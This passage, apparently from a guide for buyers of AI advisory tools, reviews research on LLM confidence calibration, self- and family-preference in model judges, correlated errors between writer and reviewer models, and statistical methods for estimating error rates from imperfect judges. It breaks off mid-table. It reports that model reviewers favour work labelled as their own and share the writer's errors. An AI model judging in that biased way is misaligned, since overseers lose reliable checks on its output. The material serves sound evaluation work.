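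Better grouping of answers can't help detect a hallucination that a model repeats word for word in every run. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that a small model repeated about 12% of its hallucinations identically in all ten runs.

### Confidence stated by the model

Some tools give a confidence level for each finding. These levels are useful if findings given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and if wrong findings tend to get lower levels than right ones.

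Models are overconfident on average. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, most of them now superseded. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. A vendor who checks a tool's confidence levels only on simple lookups could therefore miss severe overconfidence on matters of judgement.

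*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 15 models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better. A wrong answer with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence will average 0.1875. The models' scores varied widely, from 0.103 to 0.367, and five models did worse than the guesser. Higher accuracy also improves the score, so the score alone can't show how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

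A calibration table shows this more directly. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, asked each question three times, and recorded the confidence stated with each answer. These are the results for two models when the folder also contained irrelevant documents:

| Model | Range of stated confidence | Answers | Average stated confidence | Correct |
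|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0–59% | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% |
| | 60–79% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| | 80–89% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |
| | 90–100% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60–79% | 2 | 75.0% | 0% |
| | 80–89% | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% |
| | 90–100% | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of answers. It is about 10 percentage points for Fable 5 and 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also gives nearly all its answers a confidence in the top range, so a reader can't use its confidence figures to decide which answers to check. A reader who checked the 37 of Fable 5's 118 answers with confidence below 90% would find 14 of its 23 wrong answers.

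The true gaps are probably smaller. Sánchez reports that the marking program rejected some correct answers because of their formatting, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". The study is also small, and he wrote it alone at a company that is developing such audits.

To make the same table for an advisory tool, the buyer needs the stated confidence for each claim and an expert's verdict on a sample of claims from each confidence range. Each sample has to be fairly large. One of the rows for Fable 5 has 17 correct answers out of 26, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 83% for the true rate, and repeated questions make the interval wider still. If the tool only labels findings "high confidence" or "low confidence", the expert can compare the error rates for the two labels.

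Stated confidence may become more reliable, because models seem to contain better information about their accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity that was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. This is some evidence against the objection that models can't access their own uncertainty. But reading the signal requires access to the model's internals, which buyers of commercial tools rarely have.

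### Why a stable finding can still be false

If the loader drops the second sheet of a workbook every time, all ten runs will lack the same evidence and may repeat the same false finding. A tool can also look stable because it relies on prior expectations rather than the documents. For example, a tool that reports missing signatures at every small company will do so in all ten runs. Running a different model won't catch every error, because models share some errors.

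Omissions can be just as stable from run to run. In the GPT-5.4 screening study, 316 of the records belonged in the review. Both runs missed 40 of these, so comparing the runs could not have revealed those omissions. The runs disagreed about another 29, and combining the two runs raised the share of relevant records found from about 83% to 87%.

If a finding changes between runs, a buyer has good reason to doubt it, and if her time is limited, she should check such findings first. A finding that stays the same is likely to appear again in another run, but it may still be wrong, so she should also check a random sample of the stable findings against the documents.

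## Studies of models judging their own family's work

Many advisory tools use a language model to review drafts before a person sees them, and testers use models as judges because experts are slow and expensive. For example, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers for *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and estimated that human markers would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

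Sometimes a model reviews its own draft, or one by another model in its family (models from one developer that share architecture, training data or training methods). The reviewer may then prefer text like its own, or it may make the same mistakes as the writer. Hiding who wrote the draft may reduce the preference, but a reviewer that misreads a clause the same way the writer did will still approve the resulting finding.

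### The case for self-review

Checking a finding can be easier than producing it. To report the three unsigned payments, the tool has to notice three lines among 400, while a reviewer checking the report only has to read those three. In their proof about hallucination, Kalai and colleagues likewise treat classifying statements as valid or invalid as easier than generating valid ones. Checking for omissions takes more work, because the reviewer has to reread the whole ledger.

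The FRC notes that a model has a finite amount of computation for each prompt and may miss some instructions if the prompt contains many. A separate review prompt adds computation and gives the model a single task, such as finding the page behind each claim. This is why the FRC considers review by the same model meaningful if the prompt sets different priorities. It adds that a different model may catch problems the first one missed, but the guidance doesn't measure the effect of either kind of review.

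### Self-correction without new information

In the hardest test of self-review, a model looks for errors in its own answer without documents, search results or other outside help. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and co-authors found that models often did worse on reasoning questions after reviewing their answers this way. Those models are long obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

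The GPT-5 abstention experiment and the semantic entropy study showed that models have some information about their own errors. Whether a review of this kind improves a report depends on what the tool does with the claims the reviewer marks. The reviewer in the first section's example marked 24 of 30 faulty claims and 27 of 270 sound ones. If the tool rewrote all 51, and every rewrite made a false claim true or a true claim false, the report would go from 30 errors to 33. This assumption is pessimistic because a rewrite can leave a sound claim sound. If the tool instead sent the 51 claims to a person with the documents, she could correct the 24 errors and leave the other 27 claims alone. The FRC's guidance allows either approach, and a buyer should ask which one the tool uses.

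### Separating preference from quality

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than its quality warrants. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024) measured it by comparing the scores a model gave its own text with those it gave other models' text. Models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. However, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato et al., 2025) points out that a model that writes better answers will give itself higher scores even if it judges fairly.

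*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, judging its own answers against those of Llama 3.1-70B, chose its own 52.3% of the time. Llama chose Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, and three other models, judging together, chose them 54.5% of the time. Qwen seems to have favoured itself by Llama's standard, but slightly underrated its own work by the standard of the other three models.

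Spiliopoulou and colleagues measured how much models favor their own and their family's answers, using human ratings as the standard. Nine models each answered 596 prompts. Three trained people rated each answer on qualities such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models then rated the answers too. The researchers fitted an equation that predicts a judge's score from the human score, with separate terms for the judge's general severity, for its own answers and for its family's answers. If a judge gives 0.65 to its own answer and 0.40 to another model's answer that people rated equally good, its self-preference is 0.25.

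GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-preference was only about 0.02, but most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, and a gap of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could come entirely from the choice of judge. For these two models the effect was larger on factual correctness, which matters most in an advisory report. However, most models showed less self-preference on summaries than on open-ended questions, and summarising documents is closer to what an advisory tool does.

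The human raters were an imperfect standard. All three agreed 81% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, averaged only 0.28.

Newer models don't all favour their own answers. Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They counted how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%.

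In that study, Chen and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably fairer. Self-preference was much lower in larger Qwen2.5 models, at 2.1 percentage points for one with 14 billion parameters compared with 41.7 for the smallest. But reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were not consistently better. One reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-32B had a self-preference of 4.8 points and another had 0.6, compared with 2.6 for the ordinary version.

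A model that shows little self-preference can still be a poor judge. Yang and colleagues gave each model pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Llama 3.2-3B had almost no self-preference but chose the better answer only 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. A buyer should therefore check that a judge can tell good findings from bad ones before checking whether it is fair.

### A study of four model families

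Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference, a judge's tendency to favour output from its own family. They used four families of open-weight models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Four judges compared answers to 194 prompts across all six pairings of the families, in two presentation orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge assessed an answer it had written.

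Comparing how often a judge chooses its own family's answers with how often it chooses other families' answers is an unreliable test of bias, because the result also depends on the quality of the answers. The Qwen judge looks heavily biased by this method because it chose Qwen answers in 62% of comparisons and the other families' answers in 46% on average, but Qwen also wrote the best answers. The Yi judge looks fair because Yi wrote the worst ones.

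Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges on the same family's answers. The Qwen judge chose Qwen answers 7.6 percentage points more often than the other three judges, which chose them in 54.4% of comparisons. Because every judge saw the same Qwen answers, their quality can't explain the difference.

| Family | Share won with a judge from its own family | Average share won with the other judges | Difference (points) | Difference by the obvious method (points) |
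|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 6 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | 0 |

A draw counts as half a win, and the researchers calculated the differences before rounding. The average is 6.7 points, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 8.4.

One objection is that a Qwen judge might detect real merits in Qwen answers that other judges miss. To test this, the researchers had people compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing their source. Two annotators agreed on 266 pairs, and accounting for their verdicts did not reduce the family effect. This is reasonable evidence against the objection, but it isn't conclusive because the annotators disagreed on a third of the pairs.

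Familiar wording may explain much of the preference. A judge's token probabilities measure how predictable a text is to it, and tokens in its own family's answers were on average about twice as probable as those in another family's answers. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more highly rated. But when Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sides' answers in one style, Llama 3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

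A lift of 6.7 points could change which tool a buyer chooses. Suppose a buyer compares two equally good tools on 300 test cases, and judges from other families would give each tool 150 wins. A judge from one tool's family would give that tool about 170 wins and its rival 130. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time, so the buyer would probably conclude that the first tool is better.

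All four model families date from 2024, and the study covered only answers to general English prompts. It did not include closed models such as GPT or Claude, or tasks where the judge can verify the answer. It also measured choices between two answers, whereas an advisory tool's reviewer usually passes or rejects a single finding. The study doesn't show how many false findings a family preference would let through.

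### Order effects

In the same study, Awuni and colleagues found a larger problem with answer order. When they swapped the two answers, the judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen and 78.8% for Gemma.

If a judge's errors are random, swapping the order of the two answers should change the winner in at most 50% of pairs. A judge that picks a given answer with probability p in either order will change its winner with probability 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is one half. Position bias can push the rate higher. A judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time regardless of content will change its winner in 0.88² + 0.12², or about 79%, of pairs, which matches Gemma's rate.

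Anyone who uses a model to compare two reports should therefore run each comparison in both orders and record how often the winner changes. Counting a pair as a draw when the winner changes removes the advantage of coming first, but can hide a family preference. In the pairs where the winner stayed the same, the family effect was 21.1 points, three times the overall figure. The researchers don't treat 21.1 as the true effect, because some judges contributed many more of these pairs than others.

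### Labels that say who wrote the work

Many review steps include a statement that the draft is the model's own. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such a statement on ten model judges in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. The judges included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than the models in most of the other studies.

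The ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so that writing style would not affect the ratings. Each model did this 30 times. All ten then rated all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence.

When the selections were unlabeled, seven of the ten judges scored their own higher on average. The researchers then adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81% of their ratings for each criterion on two adjacent scores. After these changes the apparent preference disappeared, leaving a difference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06).

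The researchers then described each selection either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and it made no difference which model had really made the selection. All ten judges scored work higher when it was labelled as their own. Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised the scores of that work, while GPT-5.5 mainly lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's.

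In a second test, the judges reviewed research proposals, which are closer to advisory reports. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered the feasibility score by about 0.1, so a label's effect can depend on the question. If a tool uses a model to judge both whether a finding is important and whether a recommendation is practical, the two judgments might be biased in opposite directions.

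The judges showed no self-preference in the unlabelled test, which is consistent with the results of Awuni and colleagues. If the preference depends mainly on familiar wording, it should disappear when the judges have no wording to compare. An advisory report does have wording, so its reviewer may still recognise a familiar style after the vendor removes the label. Removing the label is still sensible because it takes no extra work. The vendor can call the text "a draft report" in the reviewer's prompt without naming who wrote it.

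Asking a model to judge answers on one criterion at a time may also reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had four models with strong self-preference choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then picked the answer that won on most criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the models to explain their reasoning first did not reliably reduce it.

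### Errors that models share

A reviewer with no preference can still pass a false finding if it makes the same error as the writer. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, found that models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured this on a much larger scale, with 349 models in one dataset and 71 in another.

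The measure is how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If a question has four options and two models pick at random among the three wrong ones, they will agree a third of the time. One pair of closely related Llama models agreed 97% of the time when both were wrong. This matters because a reviewer will probably approve a wrong conclusion that it would have reached itself. If it would have reached a different wrong conclusion, it may at least question the finding.

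Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than other pairs, by 6.6 percentage points in the larger dataset and 2.2 in the smaller one. A shared architecture added 7.6 points in the larger dataset. But models from different developers also agreed substantially on wrong answers, and more accurate models agreed more. A vendor who replaces a weak reviewer model with a strong one from another developer may therefore get fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors may match the writer model's.

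Awuni and colleagues cite a related paper, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025), which found that AI judges favour models that behave like them. If so, a judge can both favour a similar model's work and share its errors, which makes a high score from that judge weak evidence of quality.

### How much a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If their misses are correlated, the chance is higher:

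joint misses = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each checker misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same errors. If p is 0.2 and r is 0.6, the share of errors that both checkers miss is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 13.6%.

If 600 of the 6,000 claims in the invented reports are false, one checker will miss about 120 of them. The table shows how many would remain after a second check:

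| Correlation | Errors both checkers miss | False claims left out of 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 24 |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 43 |
| 0.4 | 10.4% | 62 |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 82 |
| 0.8 | 16.8% | 101 |
| 1 | 20% | 120 |

At a correlation of 0.6, the second checker finds only 38 of the 120 errors that the first one missed, although it catches 80% of errors on its own.

A correlation of this size is realistic when the same model checks twice. In the GPT-5.4 screening study, each run missed about 17% of the 316 relevant records. If the misses had been independent, both runs would have missed about nine of the same records. They both missed 40, which implies a correlation of about 0.68. The two runs used identical instructions, so a reviewer with a different prompt might do better.

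A less accurate reviewer can be the better choice if it makes different mistakes from the writer. If the writer misses 20% of errors, a reviewer that misses 15%, with a correlation of 0.6 between its misses and the writer's, would leave about 11.6% of all errors undetected. A reviewer that misses 25%, with a correlation of 0.2, would leave about 8.5%. (When the two miss rates differ, p₁p₂ replaces p², and √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)) replaces p(1 − p).)

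### Panels of judges

Some testers use several models as judges and average their scores or take a majority vote. Awuni and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues, which found that a varied panel could outperform a single judge. They also cite Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026), which found that correlated errors make a panel less diverse than its size suggests.

Because of the design effect, nine judges' votes can be equivalent to only two independent ones. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, averaging their scores reduces random error only as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges would. Nine judges are equivalent to two when the correlation is about 0.44. At 0.6 they are equivalent to about 1.6, and even an unlimited number would be equivalent to less than 1.7. At that correlation, adding a tenth similar model would barely reduce the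 error, but replacing one with a model that makes different mistakes could help.

A panel's overall result can also be misleading, because it can hide disagreements with human annotators on individual comparisons. The three models that Chen and colleagues used as a standard preferred one model's answers in 66 of 100 comparisons, and human annotators preferred them in 63, but the panel and the annotators disagreed on 26 comparisons. The panel would be good enough for deciding which of two tools is better overall, but not reliable enough for checking whether a particular finding is true.

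A panel's results also depend on which judges are in it. Awuni and colleagues used a reference panel with one judge from each of the four families. When they used panels in which one judge shared a family with a competing model, 18.5% of the results changed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend drawing judges from several families if no human ratings are available. If people have rated even a sample, a tester can use those ratings to correct for the judges' errors.

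A panel that looks for faults can instead mark a claim whenever any one judge objects. If three independent judges each miss 20% of faults, all three will miss the same fault only 0.8% of the time. But if each judge also wrongly marks 10% of sound claims, the panel will mark 27% of them. In a report with 270 sound claims, someone would have to check 73 of them unnecessarily.

### Testing a tool's reviewer

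A buyer should ask the vendor which model and version writes the findings and which reviews them. Two brands may run on the same model, so buying a second tool to check the first may amount to asking the same model twice. The buyer should also ask whether the review prompt identifies who wrote the findings.

Different developers' names don't show that two models make different mistakes, so the buyer should measure this with planted defects. Suppose she plants 100 defects in past files. She runs the writing model without the review step, then has the reviewing model search the same files separately:

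| | Reviewer finds the defect | Reviewer misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer finds the defect | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Writer misses it | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

If the two models' misses were independent, both would miss about four of the same defects. They missed the same 14, so the correlation is about 0.63, and the reviewer found only six of the 20 defects that the writer missed. The 95% interval for the joint miss rate is roughly 8% to 22%, which excludes the 4% expected from independent misses, so 100 defects are enough to rule out independence here. Twenty defects would be too few, because independent misses would produce about one joint miss and the rate observed here would produce about three. The buyer also needs clean controls to measure the reviewer's false alarms.

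If the vendor won't let her run the two models separately, she can compare the reports the tool produces with the review step on and with it off. This shows how many missed defects the reviewer adds to the report and how many correct findings it removes.

The reviewer also needs the complete source documents or its own search. Otherwise it can't notice a page that the writer's search missed, and it has to judge the finding mostly by its wording, which seems to be the source of family preference.

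Some claims are better checked by a rules-based program than by a language model. The FRC suggests adding rules-based components that check a model's output. For example, a short program that lists every payment above £10,000 without a second signature will not miss one because of its position or wording, provided the ledger loaded correctly.

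## Estimating the true error rate from an imperfect judge

Experts have time to mark only a few hundred of the 6,000 claims in the invented reports, but a judge can mark them all. The judge misses some false claims and flags some sound ones, so the share it flags isn't the true error rate. If experts also mark a calibration sample of the claims, the tester can measure both kinds of mistake and correct for them.

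### The correction formula

Let r be the true share of claims that are wrong, D the judge's detection rate and F its false-alarm rate. The judge flags a share D of the wrong claims and a share F of the sound ones, so the total share it flags, p, is:

p = r × D + (1 − r) × F

Solving for r gives the correction:

r = (p − F) / (D − F)

The true error rate is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that act as judges.

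Suppose the judge flags 480 of the 6,000 claims (8%) and has a detection rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. The true error rate is then (0.08 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or about 7.5%, which is 448 false claims. The judge caught about 313 of these and missed 135, and the other 167 flags are false alarms.

The raw 8% is close to the true error rate here only because the judge's misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. With this judge, they cancel exactly when 9.1% of claims are wrong. The flagged share is too high when the true rate is below 9.1% and too low when it is above, which makes tools on either side look more alike than they are. For example, if 2% of one tool's claims were wrong and 20% of another's, the judge would flag 4.3% and 16.4%.

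The answer depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Detection rate | Estimated error rate | False claims among 6,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10.6% | 638 |
| 0.70 | 7.5% | 448 |
| 0.90 | 5.7% | 345 |

The estimated error rate is even more sensitive to the false-alarm rate, because most claims are sound. With the detection rate at 0.70, raising the false-alarm rate from 0.02 to 0.04 lowers the estimate from 8.8% to 6.1%.

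The formula also requires a judge that distinguishes false claims from sound ones reasonably well. If D were 0.20 and F were 0.10, a change of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by ten percentage points. If D equals F, the flags carry no information and the formula divides by zero. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends publishing the judge's error rates and the gap between D and F, each with a confidence interval, alongside any corrected score.

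### Why 200 random labels are too few

If experts check 200 claims chosen at random, only about 15 will be wrong, and the estimate of the judge's detection rate comes from only those 15. If the judge flags 11 of them (73%), the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from 45% to 92%, which corresponds to error rates of about 12% and 6%, respectively.

The other 185 claims are sound, so any the judge flags are false alarms. It will flag five or six, a false-alarm rate of 3%, give or take about 2.5 points. With both sources of uncertainty included, the corrected error rate is 7.5%, plus or minus about 4.4 points.

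The experts' 200 labels alone give an estimate of the error rate with a margin of only 3.6 points. In this example, the correction therefore makes the result less precise, even though it uses 6,000 more judgements. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which a judge helps. If 7.5% of claims are wrong and the judge is equally accurate on wrong and sound claims, it needs to be right about 94% of the time to give a more precise estimate than the experts' labels alone. Even when half the claims are wrong, which is where a judge helps most, it needs to be right about 85% of the time.

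Lee and colleagues compared seven judges with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which they describe as easier for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Both tests concern preferences between answers, so a buyer has to measure the judge's accuracy again on claims based on documents.

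The correction removed the bias. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, the 95% intervals around the corrected score contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at a few values of the true score where the judge's mistakes cancelled out.

To estimate the detection rate to within ten points, the tester needs about 80 wrong claims, and she would have to label nearly 1,100 random claims to find that many. She could instead make wrong claims by altering sound ones, but the judge may catch these more easily than real errors. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten claims of each kind, then using the judge's early results to decide how many more of each to collect. In the running example, their rule gives about 43 wrong claims and 157 sound ones. This narrows the margin of error only from 4.4 to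 4.1 points, because the false-alarm rate is still uncertain.

### Oversampling flagged claims

A tester can find more wrong claims with the same 200 labels by choosing more of the claims the judge flagged. About 65% of flagged claims are wrong, compared with 2.4% of the rest. She then has to weight the results, because her sample has a larger share of flagged claims than the report does.

Suppose she draws 100 claims at random from the 480 flagged ones and 100 from the 5,520 others:

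| | Claims in the reports | Claims the experts mark | Found wrong | Claims each label represents | Estimated wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 480 | 100 | 65 | 4.8 | 312 |
| Not flagged | 5,520 | 100 | 2 | 55.2 | 110 |
| Total | 6,000 | 200 | 67 | | 422 |

The weighted error rate is 422 out of 6,000, or 7.0%. Without the weights, it would appear to be 67 out of 200, or 33.5%. The weights also lower the judge's detection rate, from 97% (65 of the 67 wrong claims in the sample) to 74% (312 out of 422).

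*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule of dividing each label's contribution by the probability that the tester would choose that claim. The tester therefore has to decide those probabilities in advance and record them.

Oversampling flagged claims does not make the estimated detection rate more precise. All the judge's misses are among the unflagged claims, and the experts found only two there. A third miss would have lowered the estimate from 74% to 65%. With 100 flagged and 100 unflagged claims, the standard error of the detection rate is about 13 points, slightly worse than the 12 points from 200 random labels. The standard error of the false-alarm rate falls much more, from about 1.3 points to 0.4.

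A milder imbalance works best for estimating the overall error rate. With about 42 flagged and 158 unflagged claims, the margin of error falls to 2.5 percentage points. Random sampling without a judge would need more than 400 expert labels to reach the same margin.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines a few expert labels with many of the judge's verdicts, but without estimating the detection and false-alarm rates. It calculates the error rate on the labelled claims twice, once from the judge's verdicts and once from the expert labels. It then uses the difference to correct the error rate calculated from the judge's verdicts on the remaining claims.

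Suppose the experts mark 200 random claims and find 20 wrong (10%), while the judge flags 19 of the same 200 (9.5%). The judge's rate is half a percentage point too low on this sample. It flags about 8% of the other 5,800 claims, and adding the half point gives a PPI estimate of about 8.5%. The experts' labels alone would have given 10%, but the judge flagged a larger share of the sample than of the other claims, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a larger share of bad claims.

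A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ, according to how closely its verdicts follow the experts':

r = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the other claims − judge's rate on the labelled claims)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. For the judge in the running example, the best λ is about 0.6, so the estimate is 10% + 0.6 × (8% − 9.5%), or 9.1%.

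These are the margins for the running example, calculated from the variance formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper:

| Method, with 200 expert labels | 95% margin around 7.5% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | 4.4 points |
| Experts' labels alone | 3.6 points |
| PPI | 3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 2.8 points |
| Weighted sample of 42 flagged and 158 unflagged claims | 2.5 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the correction formula unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best weight is as precise as any standard method can be with the same data. They tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models, using a tenth of the votes (40 to 50) for calibration. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for the correction formula. An interval 96 points wide is useless, but the test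 was severe because it combined a weak judge with so few calibration labels.

This advantage disappears if the tester reuses old labels after the error rate has changed. Suppose the tool's error rate doubles next quarter to 14.9%, and the judge flags 13.0% of the new claims. The correction formula gives 14.9%, because D and F have not changed, but with last quarter's labels PPI gives about 12.5% and PPI++ only 10.5%. Lee and colleagues choose the correction formula for this reason. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled claims are a random sample of the claims under test, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. PPI++ is the better choice with fresh labels from the current reports, while the correction formula is safer with old labels, provided the judge still makes the same kinds of mistake at the same rates.

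### Certifying an error rate below a limit

A buyer may only want to know whether the error rate is below some limit, such as 10%. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, January 2026) describes a test for this. The test starts by assuming that the tool's error rate is not below the limit, and certifies the tool only if the judge flags so few claims that this would rarely happen with a failing tool.

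If exactly 10% of claims were wrong, the judge in the example would flag 0.03 + 0.67 × 0.10, or 9.7%, on average. The test lowers this figure to allow for chance:

c = p₀ − 1.645 × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n + α²D(1 − D)/m_w + (1 − α)²F(1 − F)/m_s]

Here α is the limit (10%), p₀ is the 9.7%, and n is the number of claims the judge marks. The calibration sample contains m_w wrong claims and m_s sound ones. The number 1.645 sets the risk of certifying a bad tool at 5%. The last two terms under the square root allow for uncertainty about the judge, and they are large when the experts have labelled few claims.

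| What the tester knows about the judge | The tool passes if the judge flags fewer than |
|---|---|
| Estimates from 200 random labels | 6.9% |
| Estimates from 1,000 random labels | 8.3% |
| Exact detection and false-alarm rates | 9.1% |

The judge flagged 8%, so the tool fails with 200 labels and passes with 1,000. Failing means only that the evidence is too weak to certify the tool.

The test assumes that the claims are independent, that the labelled and unlabelled claims come from the same source, that the experts are right, and that the judge is more likely to flag a wrong claim than a sound one. Feng and colleagues say the 5% limit is guaranteed for finite samples, but their theorem allows an additional error that shrinks as the samples grow. With 15 wrong claims in the calibration sample, this additional error may be too large to ignore. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their approximations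 may be inaccurate when calibration sets are very small or failures are rare.

The theory also shows when the judge-based test is better than a simple test on the experts' labels. With 200 labels, a tool whose true error rate is 7.5% would pass the judge-based test about 26% of the time and the experts-only test about 30% of the time. For the judge-based test to pass this tool more often, the judge would need a detection rate of at least about 83% at the same false-alarm rate.

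In the experiments, small models classified toxic comments and hate speech, and a larger Llama model judged whether each classification was correct. Other judges assessed whether a chatbot's answers were safe. The rate of wrongful certification stayed at about 5%, and the judge-based test outperformed the experts-only test when the judge was good. PPI usually certified more of the tools that met the standard than the judge-based test did. Feng and colleagues accept this because their test shows how the judge fails, which helps a tester choose a better one. She should use separate labels to choose, because if she tries ten judges on the same 200 claims and keeps the one with the best score, some of its apparent accuracy will be luck.

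### Using only bounds on the judge's errors

Sometimes a tester has a rough idea of the judge's error rates from earlier work. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, April 2026) describes a method that uses this knowledge to set upper and lower bounds on those rates.

Suppose earlier tests suggest that the detection rate is between 0.60 and 0.80 and the false-alarm rate between 0.02 and 0.04. If the judge flags 8% of claims, the correction formula then puts the error rate between 5.3% and 10.3%, apart from sampling error. Within these bounds, the method finds the combination of error rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate that makes the experts' labels and the judge's flags, taken together, most probable. Even if the judge caught only 7 of the 15 wrong claims in the calibration sample, the estimated detection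 rate would not fall below 0.60.

Without bounds, the method was about as accurate as PPI++ in the experiments, as Chen and colleagues' theory predicts. With correct bounds it was clearly more accurate, especially when there were few expert labels or the judge was poor. Wrong bounds, however, bias the estimates. In simulations with 50 expert labels and 10,000 judgements, narrow bounds far from the truth made the estimates as inaccurate as those from PPI++ or worse, while wider bounds did less harm.

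Shen and colleagues also applied bounds from a hate speech dataset to a dataset of toxic comments. The method still beat the alternatives, but this was an easy test because the judge behaved almost identically on both datasets. It caught 94.8% of errors in one and 93.9% in the other, with false-alarm rates of 6.3% and 5.3%. Bounds from a judge's work on invoices might be much less accurate for its work on contracts. A buyer should also be wary of bounds supplied by the vendor, since overstating the detection rate lowers the estimated error rate.

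### When the correction fails

The correction formula remains valid if the tool gets better or worse, but not if the judge's own error rates change. The table applies the original rates, 0.70 and 0.03, in four situations:

| Situation | True error rate | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7.5% | 8.0% | 7.5% |
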